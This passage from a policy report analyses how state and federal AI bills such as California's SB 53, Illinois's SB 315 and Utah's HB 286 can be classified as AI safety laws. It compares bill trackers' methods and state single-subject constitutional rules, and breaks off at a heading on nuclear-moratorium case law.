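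These whistleblower rules belong with the safety duties because they protect employees who report catastrophic risks. An employee can report a violation of SB 53, or can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. The rules are broader than SB 53's main duties in one respect, since they cover catastrophic risks from all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. A law that protected AI company employees who reported unpaid overtime would use similar legal provisions, but it would not be about AI safety. Bullock criticizes the Great American AI Act draft for protecting only reports of violations of federal law, because he thinks legal AI development could create serious dangers.

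A bias audit is harder to classify under the duties test because it can meet every part of the test except the word "dangerous". Suppose a state requires developers of hiring tools to test each tool on pairs of résumés that are identical except for the applicant's name. One tool recommends interviews for 300 of 1,000 applicants with one set of names and 210 of 1,000 with the other, so the second group's rate is 70% of the first group's. The law sets a minimum of 80%, so the developer must fix the tool, have an outside auditor check the repair and report the failure to the state.

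The developer has found, reduced and reported bad model behavior. The law's duty to reduce that behavior is stricter than SB 53's because the legislature set the threshold. This is an AI safety law in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, and the only way to tell that it falls outside the narrow sense is to look at the harm.

Some bills apply a single set of duties to several harms. Illinois's HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would require frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan". It also provides for incident reports, whistleblower protection and third-party audits of large frontier developers. Someone who saw only the list of duties would probably think the bill was very similar to SB 315 and miss the part about children.

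The duties test therefore can't replace the harm test, but it can correct mistakes in applying it. For example, if a bill's findings describe engineered pandemics but its only operative section requires a price list, the bill would pass a carelessly applied harm test but fail the duties test.

### Weak duties and missing ones

If Bullock is right about thin frameworks, one could object that SB 53 is too weak to count as a safety law. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has nearly the same sentence. Both legislatures evidently thought disclosure would not be enough by itself.

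But weak enforcement doesn't change a law's subject. A city law that requires smoke detectors but fines landlords only $20 for leaving them out is a weak fire safety law, and it would be strange to call it a housing law because the fine is low. SB 53's duties are all directed at catastrophic risk, however lightly the state enforces them. A tracker could record weak enforcement in a separate column, which would also make readers less likely to take the word "safety" as a guarantee.

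The answer is different when a bill gives developers no duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Virginia's SB 384 directs a state commission to study a possible IVO system, whereas earlier versions would have created one. The study might lead to a safety law, but the bill doesn't require developers to do anything.

SB 813 is harder to classify. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the nation, and the word "safety" appears in the title of the chapter it adds to California's code. An earlier digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill once dealt much more with catastrophic risk. Private bodies would have certified AI models and applications, after submitting plans that covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models escaping control. Certification would have given a developer some protection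 in court, through a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

The signed act drops that list of dangers and the presumption. A court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The act applies to all kinds of AI systems, so the state could designate an IVO that specializes in hiring software. Under the duties test, SB 813 is a law about auditors, not an AI safety law in the narrow sense, despite its title. That would change if California later required SB 53's large developers to have an IVO judge their safeguards, because the expertise that SB 813 certifies would then be part of a duty to reduce catastrophic risk.

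## Bills with mixed contents: how much must concern safety

SB 53 has a section on CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, but few people would call it a law about university computing for that reason. Utah's HB 286 is a harder case because it had a plan for protecting children alongside its plan for preventing catastrophes. A predominance test asks whether safety provisions, here in the narrow sense, make up the greater part of such a bill. The answer depends on what one measures:

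- the share of the bill's sections that deal with safety;
- the share of its binding duties that are safety duties;
- the share of the people and companies it regulates that have safety duties;
- whether anything substantial would remain if legislators removed the safety provisions.

A bill passes any of the share tests if the safety share is above half. It passes the removal test if little of substance would remain without its safety provisions.

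### Five sections out of 45

The measures give very different answers for the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated in 2026. Bullock counts 45 sections and lists five as the noteworthy provisions on catastrophic risk:

- Section 102 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing federal body, a basis in statute and $100 million a year.
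- Section 111 would require transparency and incident reports from frontier developers, much as SB 53 does.
- Section 112 would set up the system of licensed independent assessors.
- Section 301 would renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cybersecurity.
- Section 411 would direct federal agencies to form alliances with friendly governments on AI research and technical standards.

Five sections out of 45 is 11%. The list is debatable, since Section 301 renews a law that Congress passed long before frontier models existed, and Section 411 is largely about research cooperation. Without those two, the figure is 7%. Bullock discusses the draft's whistleblower section separately, and adding it to his five gives 13%, so no reasonable count comes close to half.

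The other sections cover subjects such as AI education in schools, labor market data and a national research resource. Bullock accepts that the draft is not exclusively about AI risk, but he calls it "a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill". He may be describing only the part he works on.

But his description is easier to defend if you count the duties on AI companies. Most of the duties he describes come from the sections on transparency and independent assessors. Judging by their titles, the sections on schools and labor data mainly instruct or fund public bodies. A lawyer advising a frontier developer would probably spend most of her time on Sections 111 and 112.

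The draft fails the removal test because taking out Bullock's five provisions would leave 40 sections, including a three-year override of state laws on AI development. The override is a significant part of what remains, since Bullock thinks its damage would outweigh the draft's benefits.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, has nine sections. If Congress moved Bullock's five provisions unchanged into a nine-section bill, their share would rise from 11% to 56%, even though no company would have new duties. Section counts therefore mostly reflect how legislators group their proposals into bills. They can also mislead within a single bill, because one section may rename a committee while the next sets up a system of audits.

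Counting regulated parties will understate the safety content of almost any bill that combines frontier duties with a rule for ordinary businesses, because drafters deliberately confine frontier duties to a few companies. Suppose a state bill puts ten safety duties on five frontier developers and requires 20,000 employers to tell job applicants when they use hiring software. The frontier developers have ten of the bill's eleven duties but are about 0.025% of the regulated parties.

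### Utah's two plans

The January 28 substitute for HB 286, in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have added 13 sections to the state code. One deals only with the public safety plan for catastrophic risks, and one only with the child protection plan. The other 11 contain definitions, penalties, whistleblower rules and other material that mostly serves both plans.

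Counting duties is more informative. For a large frontier developer that also runs a popular chatbot, the bill has seven main duties on catastrophic risk:

- write, publish and follow a public safety plan;
- publish and justify any material change to it;
- publish summaries of risk assessments before deploying a new frontier model;
- make no misleading statements about following the plan;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days;
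- tell the police or a similar agency within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

The child protection side has counterparts to the first five of these duties but not to the 24-hour report or the quarterly summaries, so seven of the 12 duties (58%) concern catastrophic risk. A reader could divide the duties differently, for example by treating publication of a changed plan as part of having a plan. But counting the subjects each plan must cover gives nearly the same ratio, with ten for the public safety plan and seven for the child protection plan.

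The share of regulated parties with catastrophic-risk duties is higher still, at 100%. Every large frontier developer would have needed a public safety plan. Only those operating a "covered chatbot", with at least a million monthly users and a foreseeable audience of minors, would also have needed a child protection plan.

HB 286 nevertheless fails the removal test. Without its provisions on catastrophic risk, it would still have required AI companies to publish child protection plans and report incidents in which a chatbot caused severe emotional distress to a minor. The maximum penalty for repeat violations would still have been $3 million. Utah legislators could easily have passed the remaining provisions as a separate law. They considered another chatbot bill, HB 438, in the same session. It passed the House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built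 a shield against AI harm*.

If legislators had instead removed the child protection provisions from HB 286, the remaining bill would have been very close to SB 53. HB 286 therefore combined two fairly complete bills that shared definitions and penalties. Most of its duties concerned catastrophic risk, so in that sense it was primarily about AI safety, but by a much smaller margin than SB 53.

News coverage would not have helped a reader classify HB 286. KSL describes the bill's failure, at the close of the session on March 6, as a setback for Utahns who wanted rules on how AI affects their jobs, health care and children's schools, but the bill had no specific duties on hiring, medical decisions or schools. The article's summary of what the bill would have done also omits the child protection plan.

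### Nebraska, Tennessee and the value of a label

HB 286 was one of several bills that added child protection to California's model. In *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states with such bills. They contrast these with Massachusetts, whose bill reproduced the California text.

Unlike Utah's bill, Nebraska's LB 1083 covered two sets of companies. The summary in Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026) lists large frontier developers and, separately, "large chatbot providers" with at least 10 million monthly users in the United States. A company that offered a chatbot that large but built it on another company's model would apparently have had child protection duties but no catastrophic-risk duties. The share of regulated companies with safety duties would therefore have depended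 on how many such providers there were, which a reader could not learn from the bill.

The penalties are another way to weigh the bill's two halves. A large frontier developer could have been fined up to $1 million per violation, and a large chatbot provider up to $50,000. Frontier developers are usually richer, so a fine has to be larger to deter them, and the difference doesn't necessarily show that the legislature cared 20 times as much about catastrophes.

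The titles of Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) do not make clear whether it is primarily about AI safety. The official title begins "relating to consumer protection", while the short name refers to "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management". In Nebraska Legislature's *Introducer's Statement of Intent LB1083*, the sponsor gives child safety and public safety equal prominence. The bill would also have created a fund for youth mental health services.

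The committee then voted 7 to 0 to advance LB 1083 with an amendment that would have deleted all of this. The replacement text covered only chatbots with human-like features. It would have required their operators to put users' interests ahead of profit and to keep minors away from those features. The bill would have kept its number but no longer addressed catastrophic risk. The legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on April 17, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

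Another mixed bill became law in Nebraska on the same day. FastDemocracy's *LB 525* (2026) lists it as adopting both the Agricultural Data Privacy Act and the Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. Farm data and chatbots have little in common, and removing either act would leave the other intact. Although one of the acts has "safety" in its name, the bill isn't an AI safety law in the narrow sense on any of the four measures.

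Tennessee's version, HB 1898, led to an open disagreement about classification. In April 2026, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the bill, spoke to the state's AI advisory council. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) reports that he said the bill fell within the Trump administration's exemptions for state child-safety laws because it focused on child safety and transparency and didn't set rules for how companies must build models.

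NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the Senate version, arguing that its public safety plans, catastrophic-risk disclosures and penalties for frontier developers fell "well outside" the exemption. Both sides had an interest in how the bill was classified, because a child-safety label could have protected it from a federal challenge.

NetChoice seems right about the provisions it named. A plan for dealing with AI help on biological weapons isn't a child-safety measure just because the next section is about children. But NetChoice was discussing parts of the bill, whereas Doris was describing the whole. If someone classified each provision separately, the child protection duties could qualify for an exemption while the frontier duties might not, and nobody would have to decide what the bill was primarily about. This is a good reason to avoid the predominance test wherever the law allows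 a bill to be split.

StateScoop reports that amendments had already narrowed both halves of the bill. They limited the frontier duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and the chatbot duties to services with at least $25 million in annual revenue and a million monthly users. They also tightened the definition of catastrophic risk and exempted chatbots in video games and customer service. The House passed the bill 94 to 0 on April 16, 2026, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The Senate had sent its version back to committee the day before, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists that version as dead on April 24.

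### How trackers code mixed bills

Most people who maintain bill trackers avoid a predominance test for mixed bills by allowing more than one label. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, gives each bill one or more scope letters in its *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026*. F means that a bill has provisions applying only to foundation models, frontier models or "general-purpose" systems. D stands for automated decision-making, G for generative AI, and A for provisions that cover AI systems in general.

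SB 53 and the RAISE Act have only an F. The Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee bills and Connecticut's SB 5 each have both an F and a G. On March 3, 2026, the chart had 15 entries with an F, counting paired House and Senate bills once, and seven of those had at least one other letter. So nearly half of the frontier measures IAPP was tracking were mixed in this sense.

The letters record coverage, so they can't show a bill's purpose. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* (2024) also reproduces IAPP's rule for when a privacy law is too narrow to count as comprehensive. Under that rule, a law is "narrow in coverage" if its thresholds reach only a handful of companies in practice. SB 53 would clearly meet that description.

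The Future of Privacy Forum classifies AI bills under broad headings, which don't include safety, and finer categories, which do. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) say this scheme is meant to capture each bill's "primary focus", which makes it the closest thing to a published predominance test. They put 5.4% of the 210 bills they classified under "AI Safety" and 2.9% under "Frontier/Foundation".

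Those percentages can't be shares of 210 bills. Eleven bills would be 5.2% and twelve would be 5.7%, so no whole number of bills gives 5.4%. The published figures fit a total of about 239, probably because some bills have more than one category. That total would put 13 entries under "AI Safety" and seven under "Frontier/Foundation". If some bills do have more than one category, adding 13 and seven would not give the number of safety bills, because the same bill could be in both groups.

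The "AI Safety" and "Frontier/Foundation" categories roughly match the duties test and the coverage test. Gluck and colleagues define "AI Safety" by measures such as safety testing, published protocols and whistleblower protection, and don't require the harm to be catastrophic. "Frontier/Foundation" depends on the type of model. The list of enacted and pending laws puts SB 53 and RAISE under frontier models and "strict liability", though one might expect "AI Safety" as the second label. Strict liability normally means having to pay for harm even without being at fault. SB 53 has no such rule, so that label looks like a mistake.

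Trackers' totals differ mostly because they include different bills. Gluck and colleagues report that the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025. Gluck and colleagues left out bills on topics such as elections, housing and criminal penalties because those bills were unlikely to put direct obligations on AI companies.

Even two counts based on the same NCSL list can disagree. Gluck and colleagues found that 295 of NCSL's bills set obligations for industry and 685 did not. Those total 980, leaving 53 bills unexplained. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan say NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills that year, about twice the Future of Privacy Forum's figure for bills with industry obligations. Much of this difference may come from bills that concern the private sector without requiring anything of it.

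*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, used software to sort 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The software derived 12 topics from groups of words that tend to occur together, then estimated how far each bill belonged to each topic. A bill counted towards every topic for which the estimate was at least 25%. The researchers then merged the 12 topics into seven clusters.

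With a cut-off of 25%, a bill can belong to a cluster that makes up well under half of its contents. It can also belong to more than one, which is why the seven clusters have 2,166 entries although only 1,759 bills met the cut-off. This suits mixed bills such as HB 286, which could count as both a frontier bill and a child-safety bill.

None of the clusters is about frontier models or catastrophic risk, though. The software finds themes that recur across many bills, and probably too few of the 1,804 bills were about frontier models to form one. Vermont's H.341, whose title refers to "inherently dangerous artificial intelligence systems", appears as an example of consumer protection. IAPP gives the same bill F, D and G.

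Pham and colleagues also excluded state budget bills because they cover so many subjects. That suits their purposes, but legislatures do pass AI rules in budgets. New York adopted its 2025 law on AI companions as part of its budget, as the list by Gluck and colleagues shows. If a state put SB 53's duties into a budget of several hundred sections, the bill would fail every predominance test, but frontier developers would still have to comply with those duties.

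The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, is the only one of these to use the words "primary subject" to classify bills. It separates "core" bills, whose primary subject is AI, from "adjacent" bills, in which AI is a tool or concern within another field such as health care. A program sorts the bills by searching for about 128 word patterns. A bill on deepfakes and a bill on engineered pandemics would both be core, so the categories don't show whether a bill is primarily about safety.

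A separate project at Brown has people answer yes-or-no questions about a bill, such as whether it requires impact assessments. The Center for Technological Responsibility's *Understanding AI Legislation* describes a trial on 23 bills in which a bill strongly covered an area if at least half the answers were yes. This method measures how much of a checklist a bill satisfies, so a bill devoted entirely to catastrophic risk could score badly for omitting privacy and jobs. Only one of the 23 bills defined generative or foundation models by a quantity of resources.

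The reliability of this coding is hard to judge. The Denver researchers checked their search patterns against about 650 bills that people had coded by hand, and dropped 36 patterns that were too general. Neither they nor the Brown team report how often two people coding the same bill agreed. The Brown team acknowledges that its scorers may have been inconsistent and plans to have several people review each bill. Without agreement rates, a small difference between two trackers' counts of safety bills could easily come from inconsistent coding.

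A classification can also become wrong when a bill's text changes. IAPP's letters for LB 1083 matched the bill as introduced, but they would have been wrong if the legislature had adopted the committee's replacement text. A tracker can avoid this problem with little extra work by recording which version its staff read.

### Eight state measures compared

The table applies the coverage, harm, duties and predominance tests to eight state measures, using the narrow sense of safety. The answers are this report's own, and no legislature, court or tracker has adopted them. The predominance column uses the share of duties and the removal test because section counts and regulated parties give erratic results. The amended RAISE Act would get the same answers as SB 53.

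| Measure | Coverage: only frontier developers? | Harm: large-scale? | Duties: find, reduce or report dangerous model behavior? | Predominance: mostly safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (enacted) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes; mainly CalCompute would remain |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with annual audits | Yes; little would remain |
| Utah HB 286 (died) | Yes | Partly; also harm to individual children | Yes | Narrowly by duties (7 of 12); fails the removal test |
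| Nebraska LB 1083 as introduced (died) | Partly; also large chatbot providers | Partly; also harm to children | Yes | Unclear by duties; fails the removal test |
| California SB 243 (enacted) | No; companion chatbot operators | No; self-harm by individual users | Partly; protocols and yearly reports | No |
| Colorado AI Act of 2024 (replaced) | No; developers and users of high-risk systems | No; discrimination | Yes in form, but for a different harm | No |
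| Montana SB 212 (enacted) | No; government bodies and infrastructure operators | Possibly, in the infrastructure provision | Weakly; one risk management policy | No; the right to compute would remain |
| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | No; AI auditors | No; covers AI risks in general | No duties on developers | No |

In most rows, the harm test alone decides the classification, without any need to measure proportions. The predominance test makes a difference for Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, which would have regulated two kinds of harm through much the same mechanisms. If HB 286 must have a single label, "AI safety" is defensible because most of its duties concern catastrophic risk, and those duties would have applied to every large developer the bill covered. LB 1083 is close to evenly split, so calling it either a safety bill or a child-protection bill would leave out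 about half of its contents.

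## What state constitutions and legislative rules ask about a bill's subject

Nebraska's LB 525 put farm data and chatbot safety into one act. A court reviewing a law like that may have to decide whether its parts belong to a single subject and, in many states, whether the title discloses that subject, but it doesn't have to decide which part is primary. Passing or failing a predominance test therefore doesn't determine whether a bill is constitutional.

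The California Supreme Court noted in *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987) that 41 state constitutions had a single-subject rule as of 1982. These rules are mainly meant to prevent logrolling, in which legislators bundle several proposals so that the supporters of each will vote for them all. Title rules are meant to give legislators and the public fair notice of what a bill contains. The table compares the clauses in four states where legislators have proposed or enacted frontier AI laws.

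| Constitution | Bills covered | Subject | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, art. IV, § 9 | All statutes | "But one subject" | Must express the subject |
| Illinois, art. IV, § 8(d) | All except appropriations and bills that codify, revise or rearrange laws | "Confined to one subject" | No requirement |
| Michigan, art. IV, § 24 | All laws | No "more than one object" | Must express the object |
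| New York, art. III, § 15 | Only private and local bills | No "more than one subject" | Must express the subject |

New York's constitution limits private and local bills, which deal with a particular person or place, to one subject. The RAISE Act is a general law, so its sponsors could have added rules on an unrelated subject, such as dairy farming, without breaking this clause.

Michigan's clause uses the word "object," which suggests purpose, so it comes the closest of the four to a test of what a law is for. But a Michigan court still wouldn't have to rank a law's purposes. The same section of the constitution also bars either house from amending a bill in a way that changes its "original purpose."

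The federal Constitution has no single-subject rule. Members of Congress can object to matters that aren't germane to a bill, as the California Supreme Court mentions, but Congress made that rule itself. The drafters of the Great American AI Act could therefore put frontier audits and school programs into one bill without constitutional difficulty.

### "Fiscal affairs" in California

In 1984, California's legislature passed a bill to accompany the state budget. Its title was "relating to fiscal affairs", and it changed about 150 sections of more than 20 codes and acts. One section would have started some welfare payments from the date a family applied, instead of the date the state processed the application. Others let a licensing board disclose complaints about building contractors and allowed concession contracts in state parks to run for more than 20 years.

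Governor George Deukmejian signed the bill but vetoed the section on welfare payments. A coalition of welfare rights groups and three applicants who said they had lost benefits asked the courts to enforce that section.

The California Supreme Court held that a governor can veto a whole bill or an item of appropriation, but not one section of an ordinary law. It also held that the bill before it broke the single-subject rule, which requires a bill's provisions to be functionally related to each other, or "reasonably germane" to each other or to the bill's object. The sections on contractors and park concessions had no apparent relationship, and "fiscal affairs" couldn't unite them because almost any law affects what the state spends. The court called this "excessive generality".

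The standard is still lenient. In an earlier case that it treated as the leading authority, the court had found that a single act enacting the entire Probate Code had only one subject. It had also upheld a ballot measure that made many different changes to criminal justice, because they all concerned the rights of crime victims.

In *Harbor*, the court applied its ruling only to future bills, because the legislature had been passing similar budget bills for years and a retroactive ruling would have opened many of their provisions to challenge. The one exception was the section on welfare payments. The court denied it effect because the governor could have vetoed it if the legislature had passed it separately.

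### "Public safety" in Illinois

Two Illinois cases are especially relevant here because the state defended both laws as being about safety.

The law challenged in *Johnson v. Edgar*, a 1997 Illinois Supreme Court case, began as an eight-page bill to make prisoners reimburse the state for the cost of their incarceration and grew to more than 200 pages. Legislators retitled it "in relation to crime" and then, when that was too narrow, "in relation to public safety". The final version required community notification about child sex offenders, imposed a fee on fuel to help clean up leaking storage tanks, and let employers monitor some of their employees' conversations. A labor federation sued over the monitoring, and the owner of an aviation business sued over the fuel fee.

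The court said that a subject may be as broad as the legislature chooses, but that the contents of a bill must have a "natural and logical connection". It found none, and reasoned that accepting a "tortured connection" to public safety would essentially eliminate the rule. It struck down the whole act, including the original provision on prisoners. By then the legislature had passed many of the provisions again in separate laws. The court let the state use the fuel fees it had already collected because one of the new laws had validated them.

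In *People v. Cervantes* (1999), a defendant used the single-subject rule to escape a criminal charge. Prosecutors had charged Araceli Cervantes with gunrunning, an offense created by Illinois's Safe Neighborhoods Law. The state argued that everything in the law related to neighborhood safety, but the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed about two parts. One changed the rules for shops in a food program for women, infants and children, and the other set up licensing for privately run secure facilities for young offenders.

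The state's lawyer suggested at oral argument that the changes to the food program might free up money for playgrounds. The court wasn't persuaded, noting that legislators hadn't debated those changes. It held that the law violated the constitution and upheld the dismissal of the gunrunning charge.

Gunrunning is plainly related to neighborhood safety, so Cervantes avoided the charge because of other provisions that had nothing to do with her. Similarly, in *People v. Wooters*, also decided in 1999, the Illinois Supreme Court agreed with the legislature that an adult who murders a child under 12 deserves life imprisonment, but it left a 25-year sentence in place solely because the law requiring a life sentence broke the single-subject rule.

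A challenge can also succeed years after a law passes. The Safe Neighborhoods Law took effect in January 1995, and the court struck it down in December 1999. The court rejected the state's argument that it was too late to object once the law had become part of the state's code. In principle, a frontier developer facing a penalty in Illinois could raise a single-subject defense years after the legislature acted.

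*The Single Subject Rule*, a law review article, finds that courts have mostly read the requirement liberally and rejected most challenges, so these cases are not typical. Even in *Johnson*, the Illinois Supreme Court said that a legislature must "go very far" to break the rule.

### SB 53 and an invented school grant

SB 53 combines duties for frontier developers with whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Under its formal title, the act relates to "artificial intelligence". The "relating to" clause in a California bill states the bill's subject, as California Globe explains, so a court would probably start with that clause.

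SB 53 would probably survive a single-subject challenge. Its whistleblower protections easily qualify because they help the state discover whether developers are following the act, which makes them functionally related to the other duties. CalCompute, a public cluster for AI research, is reasonably germane to artificial intelligence, although it doesn't help enforce the act.

The result would be less certain if the title referred only to catastrophic risks from frontier models. A lawyer defending the act could then argue that researchers might use CalCompute for safety testing. That argument might succeed, because under the California cases a provision is germane if it promotes or assists a law's main purpose.

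The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the bill's subject as "Artificial intelligence models: large developers" in its analysis. That describes the bill's main duties well but is a poor description of CalCompute. The committee's subject line has no constitutional effect, but someone classifying bills from committee agendas might rely on it.

Suppose a state bill has 12 sections on frontier developers, and a legislator adds a thirteenth that funds technology in schools. About 92% of the bill's sections are still about frontier AI, but whether the bill has one subject depends on what technology the schools may buy.

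If the grants are for AI tutoring software, they fit under "artificial intelligence" about as well as CalCompute does. A California court would probably accept them, and an Illinois court might too.

Grants for laptops and wiring are harder to defend. In California, the title "relating to artificial intelligence" would at least be a problem because it doesn't express that subject. The constitution provides that if a title doesn't express one of a statute's subjects, "only the part not expressed is void", so the developer duties could survive without the grants. The sponsor could try to fix this by retitling the bill "relating to technology", but that wouldn't settle the more serious question of whether laptops and bioweapon assessments belong in one bill, since "technology" might be too general to unite them.

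Illinois has no title requirement, so the title would be less of a problem there. But if a court found that the laptop grants in the thirteenth section had no natural and logical connection to the other 12, which cover frontier developers, it could strike down the whole act, as happened in *Johnson*. The argument that laptops improve AI safety by making pupils better informed would probably work no better than the playground argument.

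If a bill had one section on catastrophic risk and 12 on AI tutoring, almost nobody would call it primarily an AI safety bill. It could still be valid, because all 13 sections would concern artificial intelligence.

### How much fits under "artificial intelligence"

"Artificial intelligence" is much narrower than "government" or "public welfare", which the California Supreme Court gave as examples of subjects that are too general. It also seems narrower than transportation or ethics, which the Illinois Supreme Court listed among the subjects that courts have accepted. A bill combining frontier developers' duties with rules on companion chatbots and hiring software would therefore have a good chance of meeting the single-subject rule in either state, because all three parts regulate how AI systems behave.

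The best argument against a very broad AI bill may come from an older Illinois case, *Fuehrmeyer v. City of Chicago* (1974), which the court described in *Johnson*. The legislature had passed one act to take away local governments' power to regulate many occupations, from architects to funeral directors and water well contractors. These occupations were covered by 30 separate licensing acts. The new act treated them all in much the same way, but the court considered each one a separate subject.

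Suppose a legislature passed one bill on the use of AI by doctors, insurers, farmers, landlords and police, with different rules for each. The bill's defenders would say that its subject was AI. A challenger could cite *Fuehrmeyer* and reply that the bill regulated five occupations that happened to use similar software. The challenger's argument would get stronger as AI became an ordinary part of most work, because "relating to artificial intelligence" would then cover nearly as much as "relating to fiscal affairs" did in 1984.

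The best defense would be to show that the sections worked together, for instance by using the same definitions, incident reports and enforcement agency. Utah's HB 286 did this with its plans for public safety and child protection. A bill that gathered unrelated AI proposals would be easier to challenge, even if every section mentioned AI.

"AI safety" would be a narrower subject than "artificial intelligence", and a court could accept it without choosing between the term's narrow and broad senses. Protections against engineered pandemics and against chatbots that encourage self-harm both concern dangerous behavior by AI models, a much closer connection than the one between fuel fees and child sex offenders. A court that upheld a bill containing both protections would have decided only that they could belong in one bill, not that both were safety laws for any other purpose.

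### How a loan bill became SB 315

Illinois's frontier law is called "An Act concerning business" because it started as a bill about loans. Senator Don Harmon introduced it as SB 315 in January 2025. The original text made a technical change to the section naming the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, apparently adding or removing a single "the" (Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, 2025). On the same day, Harmon filed SB 316, which made a similar change to the Payday Loan Reform Act (Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316*, 2025).

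Bills like these are often called shell bills. They do almost nothing, but legislators can fill them in later, after they have already passed some of the early stages. The Senate's Executive Committee approved SB 315 by 11 votes to 0 in March 2025, when it was still about the name of a loan law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill then sat idle for about a year.

Senator Mary Edly-Allen had introduced the AI proposal as a separate bill in February 2026. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) included a consortium to plan a public computing resource called ILCompute. The Senate assigned the bill to the Executive Committee, and the record for the next day lists it as going "To AI and Social Media". It never reached a vote of the full Senate.

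Edly-Allen used SB 315 instead. On May 11, 2026, she filed an amendment "replacing everything after the enacting clause", the standard opening words of a bill, with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*). The Executive Committee recommended this amendment and a second one, each by 13 votes to 0. On May 21, the Senate adopted those two and two more, the last of which Edly-Allen had filed that day, then passed the bill 52 to 5. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, 16 days after the first AI text appeared in the bill.

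Legislators did replace an unrelated bill, but this doesn't mean the resulting law breaks the single-subject rule. The loan provision was removed before the Senate voted, and replacing a bill's subject doesn't give the final act a second one. In *Cervantes*, an amendment similarly deleted every word of the original bill except its opening formula. The Illinois Supreme Court mentioned this when recounting the law's history, but it found the violation in the unrelated provisions of the final act.

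Michigan's rule on original purpose would make the same maneuver more open to challenge there, because a bill on predatory loans and one on frontier models have no obvious purpose in common. The state could perhaps argue that a bill changing one word had no real purpose to preserve.

The provisions of SB 315 fit together well. The act imposes duties on developers and supports those duties by protecting whistleblowers and exempting incident reports from public-records requests. The text that passed does not include ILCompute, so the question about CalCompute does not arise in Illinois.

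Classifying the bill by keyword search could still give the wrong result. To add its public-records exemption, the bill reprints a long list of existing ones, including those for library circulation records, radon licensing and prepaid college tuition (Illinois General Assembly).

### Captions, findings and committees

LegiScan lists SB 315 under the caption "BUSINESS-TECH", where "tech" almost certainly refers to the technical change in the original loan bill, not technology. The abandoned SB 3312 had a much more informative caption, "AI SAFETY MEASURES ACT".

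Findings can be better evidence than captions because legislators use them to explain why they are acting. SB 53 has findings about catastrophic risk. SB 315 goes straight from its short title to its definitions, so a reader has to infer its purpose from what it requires or what its sponsors said. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, as saying that the bill protects against "the most catastrophic risks" AI systems pose to public safety. An Illinois court could consider statements like this, since the judges in *Cervantes* looked at the legislative debates as well as the text.

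Committee referrals are less useful because they may depend on how a chamber divides its work or on what its leaders want. An Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection examined SB 53, although the act is mainly about catastrophic risk. Both chambers in Illinois sent SB 315 to committees called "Executive", a name that doesn't indicate the bill's subject.

### Colorado's special session

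When a governor calls a special session, how a bill is classified can matter before anyone votes on it. On August 6, 2025, Governor Polis called Colorado's legislature into special session to address a budget shortfall, among other subjects. His *Executive Order D 2025 009* (2025) limited the session to the subjects it listed, as the state constitution requires.

The AI item in the special session's call concerned the "fiscal and implementation impact" of the state's 2024 AI Act on consumers, businesses and government, according to the governor's press release, quoted by LexBlog. In *Special Session Planning* (2025), a legislative leadership committee reminded members that the courts require every bill in a special session to have a "rational nexus" to an item in the call.

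A bill to delay or repeal the 2024 act would have met that requirement easily. A copy of SB 53 probably would not have, because planning for catastrophic risks from frontier models has little to do with the cost of implementing a law on algorithmic discrimination. Calling either one an AI safety bill would have made no difference, because the governor had defined the item by naming an existing law, and a bill had to be connected to that law. The legislature used the session only to postpone the act.

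## What courts ask when a case turns on whether a law is about safety

xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the legislature replaced the Act before any judge had ruled on the suits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 either, so there is no direct precedent for how a court would classify a frontier AI law.

The best guide is a group of older cases about nuclear power, hazardous waste and trucks. In these cases, judges had to decide whether a state law was about safety because the answer affected whether federal law preempted it. The cases are only analogies, because the judges were interpreting statutes that Congress wrote for those industries, and Congress has passed no comparable statute on AI models.

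The cases also differ on what evidence counts. Judges looked at the state's reasons for acting, at how its law affected something the federal government regulated, or only at which activity the law covered.

### An economic reason for a nuclear moratorium

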